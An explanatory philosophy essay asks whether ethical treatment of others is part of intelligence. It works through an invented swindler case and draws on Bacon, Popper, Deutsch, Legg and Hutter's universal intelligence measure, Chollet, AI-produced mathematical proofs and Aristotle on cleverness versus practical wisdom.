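# Is responsibility to others part of intelligence, or is intelligence for gaining knowledge?

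## What does it mean to say that ethics is part of intelligence?

Intelligence is, roughly, the capacity to understand, to learn and to solve problems. Philosophers and scientists disagree about whether it has anything to do with how an intelligent being treats others. On the accumulation view, the goal of intelligence is the growth of knowledge. On the performance view, intelligence is the ability to reach goals or solve problems, whatever they are. Neither view requires an intelligent being to be kind or fair. On the ethical view, ethical relations to others are part of what intelligence is. This view can mean at least four different things, and an argument for one of them often doesn't support the other three.

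An invented case shows the differences. A swindler moves to a new town every few years. Within an evening he knows who is lonely, who is vain and who has savings. He may keep up a friendship for two years before he mentions an investment. Everyone he deals with ends up poorer, and several have lost their homes. He feels no regret. Most people would probably call him intelligent, but somebody might answer that he is less intelligent than he seems, or that he is misusing the intelligence he has.

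### Four claims

| Claim | Content | What follows for the swindler |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity claim | Nothing is intelligent at all unless it stands in ethical relations to others. | If he stands in no such relations, he is not intelligent. |
| Origin claim | Intelligence arises, in a species or a child, only through relations with others. | Whatever intelligence he has, he owes to other people. |
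| Purpose claim | Intelligence is for the good of others, so using it otherwise misuses it. | He is intelligent and misuses his intelligence. |
| Excellence claim | Intelligence can exist without ethics, but its full or best form cannot. | He is intelligent, but less so than he could be. |

"Standing in ethical relations" may mean treating others well, which the swindler never does. Or it may mean only being answerable to others, so that they can rightly demand reasons, apology or repair. The swindler is answerable to everyone he has robbed, whether or not he ever pays them back. On this second reading he stands in ethical relations, so the claim that intelligence requires them gives no reason to deny that he is intelligent.

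Each of the four claims can be true while the other three are false. Suppose the origin claim is true, and no child learns to talk or plan unless older people talk to it and look after it. The swindler was raised this way, but it does not follow that he lost his intelligence when he stopped caring about anybody, that his intelligence is incomplete, or that he holds it for the public benefit. Similarly, a child can get a first language only from other speakers, but can still grow up to lie fluently in it.

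Medicine illustrates the purpose claim. Most doctors would agree that medical knowledge is for the good of patients. A doctor who poisons a patient abuses that knowledge, but he may still have all of it, and he could in principle have worked it out alone. If only the purpose claim is true, the same holds for the swindler, who abuses his intelligence but may not lack any of it.

A cook with no sense of smell illustrates the excellence claim. He can make decent meals from recipes but will never be among the best. The swindler might be like that. He notices that a widow dreads being alone, but not that her dread gives him a reason not to take her savings, so he misses something about his situation. The comparison doesn't support the origin claim or the purpose claim, because nobody had to teach other cooks to smell, and smelling is not the purpose of cooking.

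Suppose the necessity claim is true, and intelligence requires an ethical relation for as long as it lasts, just as a game of chess requires an opponent. Suppose also that a freak accident assembles an adult out of raw matter in the middle of a crowd, under the same obligations as everyone else there. This adult could be intelligent without any upbringing, so the origin claim would be false. Nothing would follow about whose good intelligence is for, since chess players need opponents but need not play for their opponents' good. The excellence claim would also be false, because anyone who makes it accepts that intelligence can exist without ethics. The necessity and excellence claims are the only two of the four that cannot both be true.

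### Causes and constitutive conditions

A man might be a bachelor because he quarrelled with his fiancée last spring. The quarrel is a cause, but he would still be a bachelor if he had never met her. Being unmarried is a constitutive condition, meaning it is part of what being a bachelor is. If he marries tomorrow, he stops being a bachelor at that moment, whatever happened last spring.

Shamik Dasgupta (2017), in *Constitutive Explanation*, illustrates the same contrast with a table. We can explain why there is a table in the room by saying that someone put it there yesterday, or by saying that some pieces of wood form the shape of a table. Both explanations are correct, and they do not compete. Ylikoski, in *Causal and constitutive explanation compared*, notes that constitution holds at a single time, whereas the cause of an event typically comes before it.

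The origin claim is about what causes intelligence. To support the ethical view, the necessity claim must be about what intelligence consists of, and so must the excellence claim, though only for intelligence in its full form. A cause of something need not be part of it. Quarrelling, for example, may keep a man a bachelor without being part of what it is to be one. So even if children become intelligent only among other people, it doesn't follow that intelligence is a relation to other people.

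Philosophers who write about autonomy, or self-government, have also had to distinguish what produces it from what it consists of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* divides theories that tie autonomy to relationships into causal and constitutive ones. Jennifer Nedelsky's remark that people become autonomous through parents, teachers and friends is a causal claim, so an autonomous adult could still live as a hermit. Marina Oshana argues for a constitutive theory, on which a slave lacks autonomy however good his upbringing was, because slavery takes away his actual power over the direction of his life. A defender of the necessity claim needs a constitutive argument like Oshana's, which studies of childhood alone cannot supply.

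Even if every intelligent being stands in ethical relations, it doesn't follow that ethics is part of intelligence. In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) distinguish three roles that interaction can play in our understanding of one another: contextual, enabling and constitutive. An enabling condition is necessary for something without being part of it, as oxygen is necessary for thinking but breathing isn't part of intelligence. Ethical relations might likewise enable intelligence without being part of it. They do hold that interaction can be more than a context, and can even replace mechanisms inside the individual. But an interaction need not be ethical (a swindle is one example), so this doesn't show that ethics is part of intelligence.

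### Three senses of "for"

The claim that intelligence is for gaining knowledge depends on what "for" means, and people use the word in at least three ways. Biologists say that the heart is for pumping blood. According to one family of accounts described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology*, this means that hearts came to exist or have persisted in a population through natural selection because they pump blood. A function of this sort doesn't require anyone to have intended it, and intelligence may have one. *Towards Establishing Criteria for the Ethical Analysis of Artificial Intelligence* (Farisco, Evers and Salles, 2020) reports the biologist Gerhard Roth's view that intelligence consists of flexible behaviour and a capacity for innovation, both of which serve the organism's self-preservation.

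People also say that a thing is for whatever its owner uses it for. In that sense, a swindler's intelligence is for taking other people's savings. Sometimes "for" instead refers to the purpose a thing ought to serve. Someone can say that public office is for the public good while knowing that some officials use it for private gain.

A swindler misuses his intelligence in a moral sense only if he goes against what it ought to serve, and facts about evolution do not establish what that is. If human intelligence evolved because it helped our ancestors outwit one another, he is using it as selection shaped it, but few people would think better of him for that. If it evolved because it helped them cooperate, he is departing from its biological function. But a couple who use contraception also depart from the biological function of sex, and a critic of either would still have to explain why the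 departure is wrong.

The view that the goal of intelligence is to accumulate knowledge is ambiguous in the same way. It could mean that brains evolved to gain knowledge, that curious people want it, or that minds ought to pursue it. Evidence for one of these claims is not by itself evidence for the others.

### Knowledge, intelligence and wisdom

In ordinary speech, knowledge is what a person has found out and has good grounds to believe, and it includes knowing how to do things. Intelligence is the ability to find things out and use them. Wisdom is good judgement about what is worth doing and how to live, and most people expect a wise person to take others into account. Psychologists make roughly the same division. They test knowledge with questions about vocabulary and general information, and reasoning with unfamiliar puzzles, while those who study wisdom look at how people judge difficult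 questions in life.

The swindler knows a great deal and learns quickly, so people would naturally call him intelligent, but hardly anyone would call him wise. This is some evidence against the necessity claim, at least as an account of how people talk. It also raises a doubt about the excellence claim, since "full intelligence" may just be another name for wisdom. Aristotle used separate words, "cleverness" for skill at reaching any aim, good or bad, and "practical wisdom" for skill in deciding how to act, which requires good aims.

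Researchers have never agreed on a definition of intelligence, so usage cannot settle whether ethics is part of it. In the Cambridge Dictionary's definition, intelligence means being good at understanding and learning, and using reason to reach judgements. In *On the universal definition of intelligence*, Chen (2026) quotes this definition and objects that "understand" is no clearer than "intelligence". Chen also reviews six candidate definitions from the research literature, none of which mentions treating other people well: performance on IQ tests, complex problem-solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and the ability to predict.

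Some have concluded that science should drop the concept of intelligence. In *Can we define Intelligence?* (Haier, Flynn and Sternberg, 2016), a debate among three intelligence researchers, James Flynn recalled that the IQ researcher Arthur Jensen had reached this conclusion because there was no consensus on the concept and nobody could measure it directly. Flynn thought Jensen was mistaken. He wanted definitions on two levels, and granted that scientific theories need measurable concepts so that researchers can check, for example, whether IQ scores predict achievement at school. Early artificial intelligence researchers worked without a general definition and focused on particular capabilities such as reasoning and the use of language. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats the continuing lack of agreement on a definition as a threat to the field's coherence.

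### Is the dispute only about a word?

Since "intelligence" has no agreed definition, people who argue about the swindler may agree about him and differ only over the word. William James described a dispute of this kind. A man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them, and people disagree about whether he goes round the squirrel. He does if "going round" means passing to the north of it, then the east, the south and the west, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then at its side, then behind it. The dispute ends once both sides see this distinction.

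The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes* (2011), gives a test for whether a dispute is wholly verbal. The parties stop using the disputed word and its synonyms, then look for a sentence they still disagree about, where settling that disagreement would also lead them, if they are reasonable, to agree on the original question. If they find one, the dispute was not wholly verbal, and if they don't, it very likely was. Calling a dispute verbal carries a heavy burden of proof, according to *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, because it implies that people who argued with great care were doing something pointless.

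Suppose two people are arguing about whether the swindler is intelligent, and neither may say "intelligent" or "clever". They agree that he predicts what his victims will do, that his plans succeed and that he ruins people. If they have nothing to add, one of them has been reserving the word for people she approves of. But they may still disagree about whether his indifference makes him miss something, such as facts about his victims that a decent person would grasp, or reasons he has to stop. They can discuss this without the banned words, and the answer would bear on whether he is intelligent. The excellence claim therefore survives the test if its defenders can say what the swindler gets wrong.

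The claim that intelligence requires ethics is harder to defend. Suppose someone grants that a manipulative man has every ability and every piece of understanding, but still denies that he is intelligent. Her disagreement is only about how to use the word "intelligent". To disagree about the man himself, she must deny some of what she granted. She might argue, for example, that he does not understand people at all and only manipulates them by rote.

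The origin and purpose claims also raise real disputes, but not about whether the swindler is intelligent. Whether a child could learn to plan without anyone's care is an empirical question, and the answer doesn't affect whether the grown swindler is intelligent. People may also disagree about whether he ought to use his abilities for the good of others. That is a moral question, and Chalmers acknowledges that the test is limited here. If the parties can't use "ought", "right" or any other moral word, they may be unable to state what they disagree about, although they plainly disagree. Chalmers calls this a bedrock dispute, one that involves a concept so basic that no more basic words can clarify it. He thinks such disputes are rare, and "intelligent" doesn't seem to express such a concept, since people can use other words to describe what they admire or find lacking in the swindler.

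### Choosing between concepts

Once the facts are settled, people can still ask which concept they should use. Chalmers suggests giving each side's definition its own label when the question has the form "What is X?" Here, intelligence-1 could be the ability to reach goals, and intelligence-2 could be that ability together with decent treatment of others. Both sides can accept that a successful swindler has intelligence-1 but not intelligence-2. They can then ask what each concept is useful for.

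The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, whose method Chen adopts, thought that a definition meant to replace an inexact everyday concept can be more or less satisfactory, but not right or wrong. He judged such definitions by their similarity to existing use, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity. When zoologists stopped counting whales as fish, their concept of fish became less similar to everyday use but more fruitful for their science. A definition of intelligence that excluded the swindler would also depart from existing use, and its defenders would have to show what they gain by it.

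That depends on the purpose. Chen wants to compare people and AI systems on one scale, and proposes to define intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and benefit from the predictions. The swindler would score very well on this definition. A detective needs a concept that gives this result, because it would be foolish for her to underrate him. A school deciding what to cultivate in its pupils might prefer a concept on which he scores lower.

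The choice also has a moral side. Chalmers uses Charles Peirce's phrase "the ethics of terminology" for questions about what words ought to mean, and cites Sally Haslanger's proposal that "race" and "gender" should mean whatever best serves the practical role of those words. Similarly, *Measuring the right thing* (2025) points out that people who choose a fairness metric for a machine-learning system also help decide what counts as fairness. "Intelligent" is a term of praise, and tests of intelligence affect who gets into schools and jobs. On the performance view, some of that praise goes to the swindler. An ethical definition would withhold it, but people who learned to use the word that way might see how capable he is and infer that he is decent.

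## Why would the goal of intelligence be to gain knowledge and solve problems?

The accumulation view and the performance view both leave ethics out of intelligence, but for different reasons. Supporters of the accumulation view are impressed by how knowledge grows. A farmer today can look up the parasite that killed his great-grandfather's sheep because people he will never meet worked out its life cycle and wrote it down. Supporters of the performance view are mostly psychologists and computer scientists who want to compare people, animals or machines. They can observe whether somebody reaches a goal without having to approve of it.

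### Bacon on shared inquiry

In the *New Organon* (1620), the English statesman Francis Bacon complained that philosophy had hardly advanced since the Greeks, while the crafts kept improving because each generation added to the work of the last. He wanted a method that many people could use together. To find out what heat is, for example, an investigator lists cases where heat is present, similar cases where it is absent, and cases where it varies in degree, then rejects every explanation that doesn't fit the lists. The sun's rays are warm but the moon's are not, so heat cannot be light. Bacon thought this method would make differences in talent matter less, as a compass lets someone with an unsteady hand draw a good circle.

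His story *New Atlantis*, published after his death, describes a research college that works this way. Some members travel abroad to collect books and reports of experiments, some try new experiments, and others arrange the results in tables or draw general principles from them, so no member has to know everything the others have learned.

In *The Advancement of Learning* (1605), Bacon also wanted learning to serve "the relief of man's estate", and in the preface to *The Great Instauration* (1620) he asked readers to seek knowledge for the benefit of life rather than for profit, fame or power. This is close to the purpose claim, but it is about knowledge rather than intelligence. It doesn't support the necessity claim, because a greedy man can fill in the lists about heat as accurately as a charitable one. Bacon would also have had little reason to warn people against seeking knowledge for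 power if they could never get it that way.

### Popper on knowledge without a knower

The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that knowledge can exist even if nobody knows it. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972) he distinguished physical things, states of mind, and the contents of thought, such as theories, problems and arguments. Once people have stated a theory, it has consequences that none of them intended or noticed. People invented the counting numbers, for example, but had to discover the primes and how they are distributed.

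Popper asked readers to imagine two disasters. In one, we lose all our machines and tools and all memory of how to use them, but keep our libraries and our ability to learn from books. Civilisation could recover, though only after much suffering. In the other, we lose the libraries as well, and recovery takes thousands of years. Recovery is faster in the first case because the libraries hold knowledge that is in no one's head when it starts. Popper also considered a book of logarithms that a computer calculates and prints. Perhaps nobody will ever read most of its figures, but he thought they were still objective knowledge, because somebody could in principle understand and use them.

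On Popper's account, knowledge grows when people start with a problem, propose a tentative theory, look for its errors and end up with new problems. An amoeba also solves problems by trial and error, but its errors may kill it, whereas Einstein could look for errors in a theory and discard it without risking his life. At most, this shows that humans can make the growth of knowledge their goal and are unusually well equipped for it. It doesn't show that brains evolved to accumulate knowledge, since the amoeba's problems are about survival.

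Other people contribute to this process as critics. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Popper imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds laboratories on his island and writes papers that agree with our physics. Popper denied that this would be science, because nobody else could check Crusoe's results or notice his unconscious prejudices. The argument supports something like the origin claim for scientific knowledge. Experiments on cumulative culture bear on whether it extends to other skills. But a critic doesn't have to be kind to be useful, since a rival who hoped to humiliate Crusoe might find more of his errors than a friend would.

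### Deutsch on explanations and moral knowledge

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, develops Popper's ideas in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He wants our stock of good explanations to grow, and he describes these as hard to vary while still accounting for the facts. The Greek myth that winter comes when Persephone goes down to the underworld is a bad explanation, because another goddess with another grievance would explain winter equally well. The tilt of the earth's axis is a better explanation of the seasons, because if we changed its details, it would no longer follow that Australia has summer in December.

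Deutsch defines people as beings who can create explanations, so he would count an alien or a machine as a person if it could do this. He argues that we could achieve anything the laws of nature allow if we knew how, and that all evils are therefore due to a lack of knowledge. This is probably the best argument for the accumulation view. Even someone who only wants to cure malaria has a reason to want knowledge to grow, and she can't be sure in advance which part of it she will need.

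Deutsch thinks that moral knowledge grows in the same way, through guesses and criticism. Many philosophers object that no set of facts entails what we ought to do. He accepts this but replies that observations don't entail scientific theories either, yet we can still criticise and improve them. For example, a slave owner might defend slavery by saying that slaves couldn't run their own lives. Anyone who has visited a town of freed slaves can tell him that he is wrong, and he then has to find another defence or give up. A character in one of the book's dialogues wonders whether the only basic moral rule is never to destroy the means of correcting mistakes.

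If Deutsch is right, someone who doesn't know that cruelty is wrong is ignorant in much the same way as someone who doesn't know that mosquitoes carry malaria. A mind that kept learning would have to learn ethics too, which gives some support to the excellence claim. However, the swindler may know that he is wronging the widow and take her savings anyway. The argument shows at most that a complete mind would have moral knowledge, not that it would act on it. The argument also depends on there being moral truths to discover, which many philosophers deny.

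### Legg and Hutter's measure

The performance view defines intelligence by what a being can do with its knowledge. In 1921, the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon defined intelligence as the capacity for knowledge together with the knowledge someone already has. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) ask whether this definition would make a library intelligent. They answer that an intelligent being must also be able to use what it knows for some purpose. After comparing many psychologists' definitions, they propose that "intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

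To turn this into mathematics, they imagine an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment sends back an observation and a numerical reward. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and wins the coins if she is right. If the coins are fair, she should always guess one head. If they are biased, she may do better with another guess, and an intelligent player would notice this after a while and switch.

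The agent's universal intelligence is its average success over all such environments, with simple ones counting for more:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| π | The agent, understood as a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of observations, rewards and actions |
| μ | An environment, understood as a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward |
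| E | The set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1 |
| K(μ) | The complexity of the environment: the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it |
| 2^(−K(μ)) | The weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit |
| V(π, μ) | The total reward that the agent can expect to collect in the environment |
| Σ | The sum over all the environments |
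| Υ(π) | The agent's universal intelligence |

For example, if there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32.

| | Expected reward at 3 bits | Expected reward at 5 bits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9/8 + 0.2/32 = 0.119 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5/8 + 1.0/32 = 0.094 |

B gets the highest possible reward in the more complex environment and has a higher total before weighting, but A gets the higher intelligence score. Two extra bits of complexity reduce an environment's weight to a quarter, so B's advantage in the complex environment doesn't make up for its weakness in the simple one.

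Legg and Hutter justify the weights with Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. When an IQ test gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. A formula with powers up to the fourth also fits all four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but anyone who answered 58 would lose the mark. An agent that tries simple hypotheses first will tend to do well in simple environments, which raises its score on the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

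The measure gives sensible results in some easy cases. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played chess at world-champion level, gets a very low score because it could only play chess, which is just one environment and a fairly complex one. A crude program that only records which actions have worked gets a higher score because it can learn a little almost anywhere. A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score. No computer can calculate K for every environment, so nobody could build AIXI or work out an agent's exact score. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that turning the definition into a practical test is not straightforward.

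### When does another person's welfare count?

Only the reward affects the score. Suppose agent A earns its 0.9 in the 3-bit environment by taking food from a hungry child, and a third agent earns 0.9 there by growing its own food. If the two do equally well everywhere else, they are equally intelligent on Legg and Hutter's measure. The child's hunger affects the score only if the environment rewards the agent for relieving it or takes reward away for causing it.

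Suppose the environment now deducts 0.6 from A's reward for each theft, and assume for simplicity that the environment's complexity is still 3 bits. A's reward falls to 0.3 and its score to about 0.044, well below B's. But this doesn't make kindness part of intelligence, because another environment might reward theft, and an agent that refused to steal there would score as less intelligent than one that stole.

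The defenders' best reply is probably that intelligence and decency are different and need separate measures. Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, relies on a concept of intelligence like this one. Legg and Hutter never claim that a high-scoring agent deserves praise.

The agent that refuses to steal raises another difficulty. We wouldn't call someone stupid for turning down a bribe, because getting the money was never their goal. Legg and Hutter's informal definition can allow for this, and they quote a definition by the psychologist Robert Sternberg in which people have different goals for themselves. Their formula can't, because it makes reward the goal of every agent. They designed it this way because a tester can't simply tell an animal or a simple machine what to aim at, and has to use something like food instead.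 A defender of the formula could score each agent on its own goals. But an agent with very easy goals would then get a high score for doing almost nothing, so the defender would have to say which goals are demanding enough to count.

### Fast learners and broad abilities

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), AI researcher François Chollet objects to measuring intelligence by skill, because developers can produce almost any level of skill at a task by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks. Roughly, a system is more intelligent if it reaches a given level of skill with less built-in knowledge and less experience, especially if the task is very unlike those it has met before. Suppose two people who have never played cards take up bridge, and one plays as well after twenty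 games as the other does after two thousand. By Chollet's definition, the quicker learner is more intelligent, even though both now play equally well.

Chollet designed a set of puzzles to test this. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles include nobody to help or harm. By this definition, the swindler would also do well, because he sizes up each new town so quickly.

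Other researchers look for a broad range of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It derives ten equally weighted domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many mental tests correlate. It then scores two of OpenAI's models on these domains.

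| Domain (maximum 10) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

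Both models are now old, and newer ones would very likely score higher. The uneven scores across abilities are more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories, which would be very strange in a person.

Neither the ten domains nor the theory behind them is about treating people well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists sixteen broad abilities from one standard version of the theory, ranging from reasoning and memory to smell and touch, and notes that Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones. Their reasoning tests do include theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and want, but people need this ability to swindle others as much as to care for them.

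The researchers also had to make choices that the theory doesn't settle. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) grants that the list of abilities comes from an independent source, which AI companies can't revise to suit themselves, but points out that whoever applies the definition still chooses the weights and how to combine the scores. If Hendrycks and colleagues had multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would have scored zero. The lack of an ethical domain reflects psychologists' choice to test mental performance, so it doesn't prove that intelligence has nothing to do with ethics.

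### Maxwell's case for wisdom

The philosopher Nicholas Maxwell thinks it is a mistake to make knowledge the main aim of inquiry. In *From Knowledge to Wisdom* (1984) he argues that universities should aim at wisdom, which he defines as the capacity to realise what is of value in life, for oneself and others. Wisdom in this sense includes knowledge and technical skill. Maxwell thinks the success of modern science has greatly increased people's power to act, and that without wisdom they have used much of this power to make deadlier weapons and damage the natural world.

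He also argues that the usual policy is irrational by its own standards. Solving a hard problem rationally means stating it clearly, proposing and criticising possible solutions, splitting it into smaller problems where that helps, and keeping the work on those connected to the original problem. According to Maxwell, universities are good at splitting problems up but neglect the other steps. He thinks their basic problem is how to help people live better, so they ought to spend much of their effort proposing and criticising actions people could take about war or poverty. Instead, they mostly acquire specialised knowledge first and leave others to apply it later.

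A defender of the accumulation view can reply that no one knows in advance which knowledge will be useful. The mathematician G. H. Hardy was proud in 1940 that his work in number theory had no practical use, and number theory now protects online payments. A committee that funded only research with a clear human benefit might well have rejected Hardy's work. Deutsch's supporters could add that people fail to end wars and poverty partly because they don't know how, which would mean Maxwell is really asking for more knowledge about a neglected subject. Maxwell can accept much of this, since he wants to change research priorities without abolishing pure research.

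Maxwell's argument depends on his view that the basic aim of inquiry is to help people live well. If he is right, universities that neglect this aim are failing at their own task. But they have broken none of his rules if their aim is only to find things out. His argument therefore supports a claim about the purpose of organised inquiry, but only for those who already accept that view. It doesn't show that a brilliant physicist who ignores poverty is less intelligent than one who worries about it.

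### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased AI model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The manuscripts cover 372 groups of related results, and some claim to solve problems open for decades. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reported that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others.

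By late November the number of withdrawals was still three, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). About 42 per cent of the main results had proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) points out that passing the Lean check doesn't show that a result is new or important.

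Mathematicians disagreed about whether to celebrate. Michael Douglas of Harvard said the release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. The Association for Human Mathematics called it a show of power and asked mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague couldn't understand the manuscript about one of his favourite problems.

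On Popper's account, a correct theorem in one of these manuscripts is objective knowledge even if nobody has read it, like the figures in the book of logarithms. On the performance view, the model showed intelligence by solving hard problems, whether or not anyone learned from the solutions. The unread manuscripts are a problem only for people who think knowledge has to end up in somebody's mind.

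### Does anyone have to understand it?

In an even more striking case, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI model Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. On 20 November he released a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean, and two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified it the next day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard was excited but noted that no human yet fully understood the proof, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge said that he hadn't yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics.

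Five days after the proof appeared, Hadari and Koberda (2026), in *The Work of Mathematical Production in the Age of AI*, asked what mathematicians had gained from it. They distinguish four parts of mathematical inquiry:

- Knowledge consists of the results that are available to mathematicians, together with the arguments and evidence for them.
- Understanding is a grasp of how the ideas depend on one another, clear enough that one can question them.
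- Making sense means fitting new results into the wider subject and revising the subject to suit them. After Lobachevsky and Bolyai discovered hyperbolic geometry, for instance, mathematicians had to change their idea of what a geometry is.
- Figuring out means finding the concepts and questions that make a confused situation open to investigation. Robert Langlands did this in a seventeen-page letter to André Weil, and mathematicians are still working on the research programme that came out of it.

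When the proof was certified, mathematicians knew that the Riemann hypothesis was true and could say why they accepted it, but they didn't yet know which ideas made the proof work or where else those ideas might lead. Hadari and Koberda think that OpenAI's manuscripts also mainly added results, and they repeat one critic's question about where the conjectures are.

Their distinction divides people who hold the accumulation view. A follower of Popper can say that the proof added as much to objective knowledge on 20 November as it ever will. Deutsch wants explanations, and a proof that nobody can explain has so far given us little of what he values. Wanting explanations doesn't make ethics part of intelligence, since a hermit could in principle understand the proof alone and never tell anybody.

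Defenders of the accumulation view can also reply that understanding often comes later. Mathematicians have already started holding seminars on OpenAI's results. People have also long relied on knowledge that no one person holds. Probably nobody understands every part of an airliner, but it still gets passengers to their destination. The comparison is imperfect because each part of the airliner has an engineer who understands it and can be blamed if it fails, whereas there may be no such person for parts of the proof.

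Hadari and Koberda accept that AI systems may eventually surpass humans at understanding and figuring things out as well. Their main argument for why humans should still do mathematics is about future generations. They say that human institutions ought to help people flourish, and that taking part in intellectual life is one way of flourishing. People can only learn to take part from others who already do, through something like an apprenticeship. If one generation let the practice die out, the next might be unable to revive it. They conclude that we owe it to our descendants to keep the practice going, even if machines prove all the new theorems.

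Hadari and Koberda admit that they cannot prove the moral premises their argument rests on. Someone who accepts those premises has a reason to keep teaching mathematics to children. They also have a reason to accept something like the purpose claim, since intellectual life would then be partly for the sake of those who take part in it and those who come after them. A supporter of the accumulation or performance view could agree with all of this, but would insist that it concerns only what people owe one another, and that a machine that proved the Riemann hypothesis would be no less intelligent for not caring about future generations.

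## Which traditions tie intelligence to living well with others?

Several old traditions hold that people cannot judge well unless they also live well with others. Some describe an ability we might call intelligence, while others are about wisdom, knowledge or what makes someone a person. Aristotle is the closest to the performance view. He accepts that bad people can be skilled at reaching their goals, but he thinks a practical mind can do better than that.

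### Aristotle on cleverness and practical wisdom

In Book 6 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, from the fourth century BC, Aristotle argues that people need practical wisdom of their own to act well. He doesn't think it's enough to do what a wise neighbour tells them, the way people who want to be healthy usually follow a doctor's advice instead of studying medicine. Somebody can do what the law requires unwillingly or without realising it, whereas a good person does it by choice and for its own sake. Choosing well takes both virtue of character, which makes us aim at the right target, and practical wisdom, which makes us do what leads to it.

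He then introduces cleverness, the ability to do whatever achieves a goal we have set. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble. If the goal is bad, the Greek word for it is *panourgia*, which suggests a readiness to do anything. One translator renders this as "ruthless", and the translation on the website Ellopos has "mere smartness". Practically wise people need cleverness too, because good aims are little help to anyone if a person doesn't know how to achieve them, but they also need something that ruthless people lack.

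What they need follows from how Aristotle thinks people decide. They start from a view of what is best, add facts about their situation, and arrive at an action. A woman who thinks friendship is among the best things in life hears that a friend is ill and goes to visit her. The swindler starts from the view that money is best, hears that a widow is lonely and has savings, and also goes to visit. His reasoning is as good as hers. Aristotle's argument that he still lacks practical wisdom has three steps:

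1. Practical wisdom includes a correct view of what is worth aiming at.
2. Wickedness deceives people about what is worth aiming at.
3. So nobody can be practically wise without being good.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Aristotle thought that people form their characters by habit and come to enjoy what they do often. After twenty years of fraud, the swindler probably takes pleasure in meeting a lonely widow with savings, and the pleasure makes robbing her look like a good thing to do. He feels no regret, so he belongs with the wicked, whom Aristotle distinguishes in Book 7 from the weak-willed, who know that they are acting badly and tend to regret it. A weak-willed swindler would know that robbing the widow was bad. Aristotle says that he could be clever but still not practically wise, because practical wisdom requires acting on what one knows.

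The swindler might deny that he is deceived. He could say that he sees clearly what matters to the widow but prefers what matters to him. Aristotle's answer depends on his account of happiness, in which living well consists largely in acting virtuously. Aristotle also says that nobody would choose to live without friends, even with every other good thing. The swindler has spent years pretending to be people's friend, and has none. If he wants one, he has made a mistake by his own standards. If he doesn't, Aristotle has to say that the swindler is wrong about what is good for him. Many supporters of the performance view would reply that there is no fact about which goals are best.

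Scholars also disagree about what part the intellect plays in the mistake. *phronesis and contemplation* describes Jessica Moss's reading, which takes literally Aristotle's statement that virtue makes the goal right. On her reading, people learn what is good through perception, the intellect has no independent insight into it, and character sets the goal. The swindler's intellect might then be working perfectly and only his character be at fault, which is close to what a supporter of the performance view would say. Practical wisdom would depend on good character much as thinking depends on oxygen. Other scholars think practical wisdom itself has to grasp the right goal. They can point to Aristotle's claim that wickedness deceives us, since being deceived sounds like a failure of judgement.

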